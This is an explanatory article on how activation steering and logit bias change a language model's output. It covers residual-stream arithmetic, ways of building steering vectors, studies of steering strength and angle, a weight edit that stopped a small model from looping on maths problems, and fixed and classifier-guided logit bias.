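# Activation steering and logit bias: concept directions across the layers of a language model

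## Layers, directions and output scores in a language model

Activation steering and logit bias are two ways of changing what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model produces text one piece at a time. For each piece, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a score for every piece that could come next. Activation steering adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway up the stack. Logit bias changes only the scores. Researchers also use steering to test ideas about what the numbers inside a model represent.

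Suppose someone wants a model to write about a bridge, and the text so far is "On Sunday they walked down to the". With logit bias, they add a number, such as 5, to the score of the word "bridge". That word becomes much more likely at this step, and every other word becomes less likely. With activation steering, they add a vector that represents bridges to the model's activations at a middle layer. This affects everything the later layers do with bridges, so the next word may be "bridge", or it may be "water", with the bridge appearing a sentence later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known case, in which a team at the AI company Anthropic found a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that representation pushed the model's text towards the bridge.

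Whether the two interventions ever amount to the same thing depends on the machinery between that middle layer and the scores.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. This vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and can have tens of thousands in larger models. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of the stream at a given layer and position is called an activation.

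Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the mix to the stream at the current position. This is how information about Sunday or walking reaches the stream at the final "the" in the example. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a wider space, passes each resulting number (a "neuron") through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve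 facts.

Both sublayers add their output to what was already there. If h_l is the activation entering layer l, and F_l stands for everything that layer adds, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

(F_l also depends on the activations at earlier positions, because of attention; the notation leaves that out.) Applying the rule from the bottom of an L-layer model to the top gives

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

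The final activation is the token's embedding plus every layer's contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this the standard picture. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A late layer can read what an early layer added, even with dozens of layers in between.

### From the last activation to a probability

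At the top of the stack the model first normalises the activation. The common versions of this step divide the vector by a measure of its overall size, some after subtracting its mean, and then multiply each entry by a learned constant. What survives is mostly the vector's direction. The model then multiplies by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary:

z = W_U · Norm(h_L)

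Each entry of z is a logit, the score of one token. The logit for "bridge" is the dot product of the "bridge" row with the normalised activation, so it is high when the activation points the way that row points. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 5 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability of a token such as "bridge" from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. The model then picks a token, usually by sampling from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

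The embedding matrix encodes the token that is present, while the unembedding matrix encodes the token that comes next, so Elhage and colleagues warn against treating one as the reverse of the other. Their simplest example is a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The direction that represents *bridge* as the current word therefore need not be the direction that predicts *bridge* as the next one. The team also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A vector in those free dimensions has almost no direct effect on any logit, so it influences the output almost entirely through later layers.

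In symbols, the two interventions are

h' = h + αv  and  z' = z + b

In the first equation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The addition happens at a chosen layer and at one or more token positions. In the second equation, b holds one number for each token in the vocabulary, with zero for every token whose score the user doesn't want to adjust. v and b can each be chosen in many ways.

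### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector for "bridge" only makes sense if bridges correspond to a direction in the first place. The idea is older than today's models. In word vectors from the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a fixed displacement. For the inside of a neural network, the modern form is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into general use. Each feature (roughly, each property of the text that the model keeps track of) has a direction d_i, and the activation is a weighted sum:

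h ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

where a_i is how strongly feature i is present. Working out that a passage concerns a bridge may take a great deal of nonlinear computation. The hypothesis is only about how the model stores the answer.

Two years later Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, decided that this wording had conflated the claim that every feature is a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) he kept the second claim and split it into two conditions. "Composition as Addition" means that features combine by addition, so the activation for a text about a bridge in fog contains the bridge vector plus the fog vector. "Intensity as Scaling" means that when a feature is present more strongly, its vector is longer but points in the same direction. Steering relies on both conditions. If they hold and v is the bridge direction,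 then h + αv is the activation h with the bridge feature increased by α and everything else unchanged.

The claim that features are linear has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that all features are linear, but some models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues fairly complain that nobody can refute the weak version, because any concept that fails the test can be counted as an exception. They want each claim to name a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of data. Their example is a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Simple linear classifiers on its activations did poorly (62 to 75 per cent) at telling white pieces from black ones, but reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers when classifying pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead. The model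 did encode the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour, which a human would have tried first. On this stricter reading, a bridge direction at layer 10 and a bridge direction at layer 20 are two separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The claim that the model uses the direction also needs its own evidence, because a classifier that finds "bridge" in an activation shows only that the information is there, and later layers may not use it.

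A single MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. One proposed explanation for how the stream has room for their output is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because few are then active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into a smaller space and recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all were constantly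 active, and began to represent the others as features became rarer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, with enough sparsity, one layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read. However, the layer's width limits how many can be active together. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reading all the features back with one linear map requires a width that grows nearly as the square of the number active. Superposition is still a hypothesis for full-sized language models. Barez and colleagues point out that the usual evidence for it, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can arise in other ways.

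Superposition would mean that any steering vector also affects concepts other than its target. If the bridge direction and some unrelated direction have a cosine of 0.1, adding 10 units along the bridge direction also adds 1 unit to the reading along the other. That may be harmless for one unrelated direction, but in a crowded space many would be affected at once.

### Reading a middle layer with the output matrix

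The unembedding matrix W_U normally converts the final activation into logits, but researchers can also apply it to earlier activations. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the activation h_l from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and computes W_U · Norm(h_l) to show which tokens score highest. On GPT-2, the results often progressed from nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers to something close to the final prediction well before the last layer. Multiplying a steering vector v by W_U similarly shows which tokens' logits v would raise if it went straight to the output.

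The logit lens maps a middle layer straight to the output, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that a direction meaning "say *bridge*" at the top means the same thing at layer 10. The additive update makes this plausible, since a layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates unchanged, but it is not guaranteed, because a layer can read a concept along one direction and write it back along another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the Columbia University computer science site, argues that the lens would need a linear relation between the middle layers and the last one, and that transformers do not have one.

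*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on two open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The tuned lens, which learns a separate translation into output coordinates for each layer, did produce readable predictions from those early layers. They therefore contained the information, but in a form that could not be decoded directly with the unembedding matrix. The paper calls this representational drift. Because of it, an uninterpretable result from the logit lens is only weak evidence that a concept is missing from a layer.

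### How an added vector reaches the later layers

Suppose now that someone adds αv at layer q. Every later activation at that position is a running sum, and αv is now one of its terms. Writing h' for activations in the steered run, the activation at a later layer l is

h'_l = h_l + αv + [F_q(h'_q) − F_q(h_q)] + … + [F_(l−1)(h'_(l−1)) − F_(l−1)(h_(l−1))]

The term αv is the original vector, carried unchanged to later layers. The bracketed terms are the changes in what each later layer adds because its input is different. Attention heads at later positions can also read the altered stream, which spreads the effect to those positions.

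Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it". Deletion would show up in the brackets as a contribution pointing along −v. They found hints of it in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in some attention heads, which look mainly at the current token and write back the negative of what they read. They suggest that these parts do "memory management", clearing space in a crowded stream.

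The sum seems to be of little use for prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream's "deeply linear structure", but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this gives very little leverage. αv persists by simple arithmetic, but the bracketed terms pass through the MLPs' nonlinear functions and the normalisation step at each sublayer, so no simple formula in v gives their total. Normalisation also makes the effect of αv depend on the rest of the stream. The same vector has less effect where the stream is already long, and a very large αv shrinks everything else in the sum. The architecture alone gives no reason to expect steering to work as often as experiments show it does.

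*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether steering depends on the added vector itself or on how later layers respond to it. The researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving the responses of the layers in between in place. If those layers had quickly turned the edit into a self-sustaining change, the effect on behaviour should have survived the subtraction. The researchers built eight steering directions for each of two models, a Qwen and a Llama, on tasks about words, and seven per model had a clear effect before the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless it was done late in the network. The first layers at which much of the effect survived were 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The test is imperfect because the subtraction can overshoot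 if the layers in between have already cancelled part of the vector. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with an early self-sustaining change, and the steering effect seems to need the original vector to remain in the sum through most of the network.

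## How steering vectors are made and applied

If the steering effect depends on the added vector staying in the sum, then the source of that vector matters a lot. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for making steering vectors into three groups: some subtract activations from one another, some train the vector directly, and some take it from a dictionary of directions.

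### Subtracting activations

The simplest method needs one contrast pair, meaning two prompts that differ in the concept. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name Activation Addition. They run both prompts through the model, read the activation at layer l for each, and subtract:

v = h_l(x⁺) − h_l(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the prompt with the concept and x⁻ the prompt without it. If the pair is "Love" and "Hate", v should point towards affection. But it also contains every other difference between the two words, such as which words usually follow them. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem by averaging over n pairs, a method they named Contrastive Activation Addition:

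v = (1/n) Σ_i [h_l(x_i⁺) − h_l(x_i⁻)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the result is a difference of means.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two texts with the concept give (3,1) and (5,3), and their matched texts without it give (1,1) and (3,3). The means are (4,2) and (2,2), so the steering vector is their difference, v = (2,0). The second pair is the first pair shifted by (2,2), perhaps because those texts are about a different subject, and subtracting within each pair cancels the shift. If the texts were badly matched, the shift could remain. For example, subtracting (1,1) from (5,3) gives (4,2), which mixes the concept with the change of subject.

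Researchers used to write well-matched pairs of texts by hand, which limited the method to a few concepts at a time. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write the pairs instead. For each concept and its opposite, a model wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each side. The team made 1,000 stories per side for 1,036 concept pairs, in five languages and ten genres, for about $500. Their vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sides, excluding the first 50 tokens of every story. They define a direction by the pair rather than by the concept alone, since honesty versus deception may well give a different vector from honesty versus tact.

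They also measured how many stories a vector needs. With 8 stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories quite well, with a median AUROC (the chance that a story with the concept scores above one without it) between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors made from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. If the errors in the two vectors are independent, more than half of each vector's squared length was noise, so a vector can detect a concept well even when most of what it would add to the stream is unrelated to that concept. At 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and vectors from two halves of the full set agreed almost perfectly.

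Principal component analysis is another way to combine many pairs. As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes it, the Representation Engineering method of Zou and colleagues (2023) computes the difference d_i for each pair and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. With d̄ for their average, the usual formula is

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ_i [u · (d_i − d̄)]²

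Subtracting the average difference can remove the concept direction. In the worked example, both differences are (2,0), so subtracting their average leaves only zeros and the method finds no direction. Reversing the order of subtraction in half the pairs fixes this, because the differences become (2,0) and (−2,0), their average is zero, and the principal component is (1,0). Unlike the difference of means, a principal component has no natural sign or length, so someone has to check which end is the concept and choose how much to add.

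### Dictionaries, training and searching for text

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. Its training data are activations from ordinary text, and it learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b_0 + f_1(h) w_1 + f_2(h) w_2 + f_3(h) w_3 + …

Here w_j is the direction of entry j, f_j(h) is how active that entry is, and b_0 is a constant vector. Nearly all the f_j are zero for any one activation. Researchers look at the texts on which an entry is active, decide what it stands for, and use v = w_j as the steering vector. The cost is that the training decides which concepts get an entry. Scherbakov and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders missed true features or did worse than simpler methods, though they are also promoting a rival. (The Jacobian lens can supply vectors too, starting from a token.)

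Gradient training skips the question of what the activations contain and looks for whatever vector produces the wanted text. With the model's weights frozen, it adjusts v to minimise

−Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1); with v added at layer l)

over examples in which y is the desired answer to prompt x. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and uses the method to attack both of Olah's conditions for linearity. In one experiment he trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, one of them writing with negative sentiment. If a longer vector always meant more of the same feature, this should be impossible. In a second experiment he trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer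 for an unrelated third.

The experiments prove that later layers can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, so a vector that makes the model write about bridges doesn't necessarily represent bridges. Critics could object that these vectors are artificial, because they were trained to have these effects, and that a difference of means would behave better. Hewitt disagrees because he sees nothing especially natural about an average of activations, and he points out that trained vectors steer better. The objection still has some merit, since the experiments don't prove that an ordinary bridge vector has an unrelated effect at double strength.

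In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions learned by LoRA and ReFT, two light forms of fine-tuning, could also detect the concepts they steered towards. The directions steered well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

Input optimisation connects vectors with text. Akar starts from a difference-of-means vector for answering in German and searches for a string of tokens, appended to the prompt, that has the same effect on the activations. The target t is the activation with αv added, read at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's reply. The search then minimises

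L(s) = Σ_l Σ_p ‖a_(l,p)(x, s) − t_(l,p)‖²

where a_(l,p)(x, s) is the activation at layer l and position p when string s follows prompt x, and the sum runs over four layers. The search begins with 20 meaningless tokens and changes one at a time, using gradients to shortlist replacements, for 250 steps. To go the other way and get a vector out of a string, one can subtract the activations without the string from the activations with it. That is a contrast pair again, except that a search wrote one side of it.

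On 30 English prompts, adding the German vector at those positions made the small model Gemma-2-2B answer in German 90 per cent of the time, and the strings that Akar's search found did so 87 per cent of the time. A search for strings that make the model begin with a fixed German sentence reached only 37 per cent. A single string used for all prompts reached 73 per cent on new prompts, and 5 per cent on the larger Gemma-2-9B. When a stronger model rewrote the string into readable text halfway through the search, those figures rose to 97 and 100 per cent. So for this concept, some piece of text could have produced the same behaviour as the steering vector. Answering in German is a very easy case, though, because a prompt can simply ask for it.

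### Which activations to use

Every method that subtracts or averages activations has to read them from some position in some text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) call the choice of text and position activation source selection, and they varied it while keeping the intervention the same. If the aim is answers full of emoji, the source text could be an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same prompt with an emoji-filled answer, or only the answer. The researchers could then read activations at the last token or average them over all the tokens.

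They tried all six combinations on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets were mentioning a given thing (such as cats or coffee), adopting a style, refusing, and talking readable nonsense. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
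| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt did best, although no emoji has appeared by then. Those taken from the answer alone did worst, even though it is the only source made up entirely of the wanted behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector comes from the point where the model is about to act. On Qwen, however, the average over prompt and answer narrowly beat the last token of the prompt (0.527 against 0.506).

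A plausible explanation for that exception is that, halfway through an emoji-filled answer, the model has already used emoji but is also about to use more, so an average over the answer picks up some of the preparation as well. To separate preparing an output from having produced it, the team tested tasks that finish in one step, such as giving the opposite of a word. Given "big", the model has to produce "small", and the task is complete once it has done so. Across 16 such tasks, vectors read before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already contained it.

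They also removed the component along the "about to act" direction from the vectors made from prompt and answer together. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen, so that component accounted for much, but not all, of these vectors' effect.

An activation read just before the answer also contains information unrelated to the target, such as the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this by running the same final question and sentence opening without the instruction and examples that call for the target, then subtracting the resulting activation. This method, which they call tail subtraction, is an unusually careful version of the pair matching in the worked example. With plain averaging, it raised success on Gemma to 0.863, compared with 0.288 for no subtraction and 0.601 for ordinary negative examples.

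Each of these scores is the best found over many layers and strengths, which inflates the results for every method, as the researchers acknowledge. When they chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, reading the last token of the prompt still beat averaging over the answer. Averaging over finished text can still work, though. Scherbakov and colleagues average over whole stories and get vectors that steer, perhaps because a story about deception stays on that subject for hundreds of tokens.

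### Layer, position and operation

A steering vector is normally added at the layer where it was made, usually in the middle or later part of the network. Some methods steer at several layers, each with its own vector. These additions accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward. If the vectors at four layers were equally large and pointed the same way, the layers above them would receive four times the addition of a single vector. A strength that works at one layer can therefore be far too high when applied at all of them.

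Methods also differ in which token positions they change. In Akar's summary of the early methods, Activation Addition changes a single position, while Contrastive Activation Addition changes every position during generation. Ye and colleagues also steer only during generation, not while the model processes the prompt. Akar's German test added the vector only at the formatting tokens before the reply, so the effect could last through the answer only if the model attended back to those tokens and to the German it had already written.

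The vector can then change the activation in several ways. Adding is the most common. In the worked example, adding 0.5v to the activation (2,2) gives (3,2). Removing takes out whatever the activation already has along v:

h' = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v

For (2,2), removal gives (0,2). The point (2,2) was already the average of the texts without the concept, which had 1 and 3 in the first position. Removal therefore moves the activation below both values, to a point that no text in the example occupies. Zero along v is a neutral value only if texts without the concept are at zero.

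Clamping sets the amount along v to a fixed value c, whatever it was before. With û for v scaled to length 1,

h' = h + (c − û · h) û

Clamping (2,2) to c = 4 gives (4,2), while clamping (5,3) to the same value gives (4,3), which has less of the concept than before. Removal is clamping with c = 0. With a sparse autoencoder, the activity of the dictionary entry takes the place of the dot product:

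h' = h + (c − f_j(h)) w_j

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers clamped the dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times the highest value they had seen it take, at a middle layer and at every token. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the entry is related to the bridge, but because the clamped value was so far above the normal range, it is rather poor evidence of what the entry does at ordinary values. In May 2024, the company put Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with that entry held at a very high value, online for a day.

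### Strength, angle and norm

A strength of 5 means little by itself, because activations differ in length between layers and between models. Scherbakov and colleagues deal with this by measuring strength against the average length, or norm, of the activations at the layer. They add

δ = α n̄_l v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and n̄_l is the average norm at layer l, measured over the tokens of unsteered answers. With α = 0.5, the largest value they tried, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. At that strength the vector for overclaiming, as opposed to honesty about limits, made Qwen3-8B tell a user "I am the ultimate genius".

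This makes layers comparable, but not tokens. Adding (1,0) to (2,2) reduces its angle to the concept direction from 45 degrees to 34. Adding the same vector to (20,20) reduces the angle by little more than one degree. The addition also lengthens both activations, so α controls both the change in direction and the change in length, and the size of each change varies from token to token.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two. They write the steered activation as

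h' = βr [γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) w]

where r is the original norm and w is a unit vector along the part of the activation at right angles to v̂. The number γ is the cosine between the new activation and the concept direction, so it sets the angle, while β sets the norm. With β = 1 the activation turns without changing length, which is known as spherical steering. The paper compares six methods in these terms, including plain addition and addition followed by shrinking back to the original length.

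The pair found that concepts are encoded almost entirely in the direction of the activation. They trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the norm performed close to chance. But keeping the original norm during strong steering (γ = 0.7) badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Letting the norm grow by 20 per cent did the least damage in every split of the data and hardly changed the effect on the concept. This was the largest increase they tested, so the best value may be higher.

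It is less clear why a longer activation should help, but the benefit probably arises in later layers, whose additions become smaller relative to the stream. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves more room for everything else the token has to represent. This has some merit in comparison with plain addition. Turning an activation from a right angle to γ = 0.7 at constant length shrinks everything outside the concept direction by 29 per cent, whereas addition leaves it unchanged. But β stretches the concept and everything else equally, and the normalisation step before the next sublayer removes any equal stretching, so that sublayer receives the same input whether β is 1 or 1.2.

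### Strength that depends on the input

A fixed strength applies the same push to a text that needs it and a text that doesn't. Hsu and colleagues let the model's own activation decide. They keep a fixed direction d at each layer and compute the strength at each token:

h' = h + (s · h + b) d

The "sensing vector" s and the number b set the steering strength. This formula covers most of the operations above. With s = 0, it is ordinary addition at strength b. If d has length 1, setting s = −d and b = 0 removes the concept, and setting s = −d and b = c clamps it at c.

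Hsu and colleagues first extract d from labelled prompts, typically 200 of them. They then freeze d and the model and train only s and b, on ten examples of the desired output, with the same loss as in gradient training. On 11 tasks and four models, this method beat a fixed strength in nearly every case. In one test, where the model had to fill in two fields of a structured record, the method made one field more positive and the other more negative within the same answer, which a fixed strength can't do. However, on several tasks the trained strengths worked even when d was a random direction, although usually less well. A good result is therefore weaker evidence that d represents the concept when the strength can vary from token to token.

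The same idea appeared in a November 2026 experiment that was not designed to study steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without training it. The small model tends to get stuck repeating itself when it reasons at length. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

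Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference of means to get a "loop direction" u of length 1. It then turned to the last matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. Each column w_j of this matrix is the vector that neuron j adds to the stream when it is active. Astra changed selected columns by the rule

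w_j → w_j − α(u · w_j)u

At α = 1 the neuron no longer writes anything along u. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses the contribution: a neuron that used to add 1 unit of looping now subtracts 5. Writing m for the activity of the MLP's neurons at a token, the edit as a whole adds

(k · m) u, with k_j = −α(u · w_j) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest

to the residual stream. That is a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input. It differs from the formula of Hsu and colleagues in that the strength depends on the neurons inside the MLP and not on the residual stream. Astra edited only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most along u on looping text, so the push is strongest when those neurons are active. On practice problems, editing every column at α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, and the final edit reached 55. A random direction gave 12.5.

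In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, ZhiW and three colleagues (2026) argue that the edit is therefore activation steering, not the new kind of programming that Takehi and colleagues had announced. Two of the four also wrote the paper on contextual steering, so they had reason to see their own method in the edit, but Barry's algebra supports their conclusion. The four report that a trained sensing vector improves on Astra's edit, and that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the small model's real output. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the strengths with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the smallest k that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount while hardly moving productive ones. The resulting edit used Astra's direction, changed an eighth as many weights, and scored 51.7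 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 for Astra's edit in the same test.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44 to 52 per cent with its long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default. The edit produced its gain by stopping a fault from hiding an ability the model already had.

Stopping the loops does not require a strength that depends on the input, either. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned very few weights in the same model, and the changes were concentrated in one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. A weight multiplied by a constant gives a constant, so an edit confined to those channels amounts to adding a fixed vector. To check this, Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model and matched the accuracy of such an edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, Syed's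 fine-tuned model scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's edit 6.7. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent and Syed's model about 46. Astra's edit combined with Syed's at half strength reached 62.2 per cent, so the two probably fix partly different faults.

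## How output probabilities are biased directly

Logit bias doesn't require access to the model's layers, which steering vectors and weight edits need and most users of commercial models don't have. A user of OpenAI's API can send a list of tokens with the prompt, each paired with a number between −100 and 100, and the service adds those numbers to the tokens' logits before it samples. Values near zero slightly change a token's probability, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should force it. OpenAI supports this on only some of its models. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites similar controls at Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI, and in llama.cpp, a program for running open models.

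### The arithmetic of a fixed bias

If a token has probability p, adding b to its logit changes the probability to

p' = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

A logit bias of +2 multiplies a token's odds by e², or about 7.4. A token at 1 per cent rises to 6.9 per cent, and one at 60 per cent rises to 91.7 per cent. A token at 0.001 per cent only reaches about 0.007 per cent, so a bias large enough to settle a close choice can have almost no effect on an unlikely word. Raising that word to 50 per cent takes a bias of about 11.5. But the same bias would raise a token from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent, so the model would almost always produce the word wherever it was even slightly plausible.

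A logit bias can also be applied to a list of words. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes a simple method of topic control that multiplies the probability of every word on a topic list by 11 before sampling, which is equivalent to adding ln 11, or about 2.4, to each word's logit.

### What a fixed bias misses

The bias applies to tokens, but people usually care about words. In the example on OpenAI's help page, banning "time" takes two entries, because "time" with a leading space and "time" without one are different tokens. Even then, the model can write the word with a capital letter or spell it out from smaller pieces. A penalty on one of those pieces also affects every other word that contains it. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an early account from the text game AI Dungeon, reports that the developers had to penalise both " Paris" and "par" to keep GPT-3 from naming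 Paris as the capital of France. GPT-3 then answered "France is a country".

Banning a word through logit bias leaves its synonyms available. With "pot" banned, a model asked to complete "To make soup, you'll need a" may write "saucepan" instead. That is fine if the user objects only to the word, but not if they want no cookware in the story. The bias also applies to every sense of a word, so a positive bias on "bridge" promotes the river crossing, the card game and the dental work equally.

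A fixed bias also applies at every position, whether or not the word fits there. OpenAI suggests on its help page a bias of +5 to encourage "microwave" and a smaller value if the model repeats it too often. If a word has a probability of 0.001 per cent wherever it doesn't belong, a bias of +5 raises that to 0.15 per cent. Over 500 such positions, the chance that the word appears at least once rises from 0.5 per cent to about 52 per cent.

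### When a fixed bias is enough

Cohen and colleagues worked out when one fixed list of biases is the best possible choice. Suppose a finished answer is either right or wrong, and the aim is to get right answers while staying as close as possible to the original model. The ideal correction at each step is to add log Z(x, y, v) to the logit of each token v. Here x is the prompt, y is the answer so far, and Z is the chance that the original model ends up with a right answer if it writes v next. A fixed bias δ does this perfectly only if

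log Z(x, y, v) = δ(v) + c(x, y)

for every prompt and every partial answer. The term c is the same for all tokens, so it has no effect on the probabilities. In other words, the advantage of one token over another must be the same everywhere. That is roughly true of a token that closes an answer neatly, and plainly false of the digit 7.

They also prove that a fixed bias improves the model if the equation holds closely enough, but the guarantee is very weak. For an 800-token answer, the total error across the vocabulary must be less than 0.025, even in the most favourable case.

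In practice, they learned δ by counting how often each token appeared in the model's correct answers, giving more weight to tokens to which the model had assigned low probability. On MATH, from which MATH-500 is drawn, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 22.2 to 28.9 per cent, a gain of three correct answers on a 45-question test. LoRA fine-tuning did better. The learned biases promoted digits, mathematical formatting and the marker that ends the answer, and discouraged restating the question, but they did not indicate which theorem to use.

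### Letting a second model read the text

Since the ideal correction depends on the text so far, one remedy is to have something read that text. Researchers built several such methods around 2021. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, uses a classifier that looks at an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished one will have some attribute a, such as politeness. As *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) describes it, the classifier changes the model's output probabilities to make the attribute more likely in future text. For each candidate token v,

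z'_v = z_v + log P(a | text so far, v)

By Bayes' rule, the result is the model's distribution over the next token, given that the text will turn out polite. Cohen and colleagues derived the same correction for a right answer instead of politeness, so FUDGE's bias would be ideal if its classifier were perfect.

GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, gets the same kind of probability from a small language model that has learned to write in two ways, one for each value of a control code. It compares how likely the text would be under each code. If both classes are equally common,

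P(a | text) = P(text | a) / [P(text | a) + P(text | not a)]

DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, skips the classifier and uses two extra language models. One, the expert, learned from text with the attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, learned from text without it. With z⁺ and z⁻ for their logits, the steered logits are

z' = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Where the expert and the anti-expert agree about the next word, the bias is zero, so most ordinary words are left alone.

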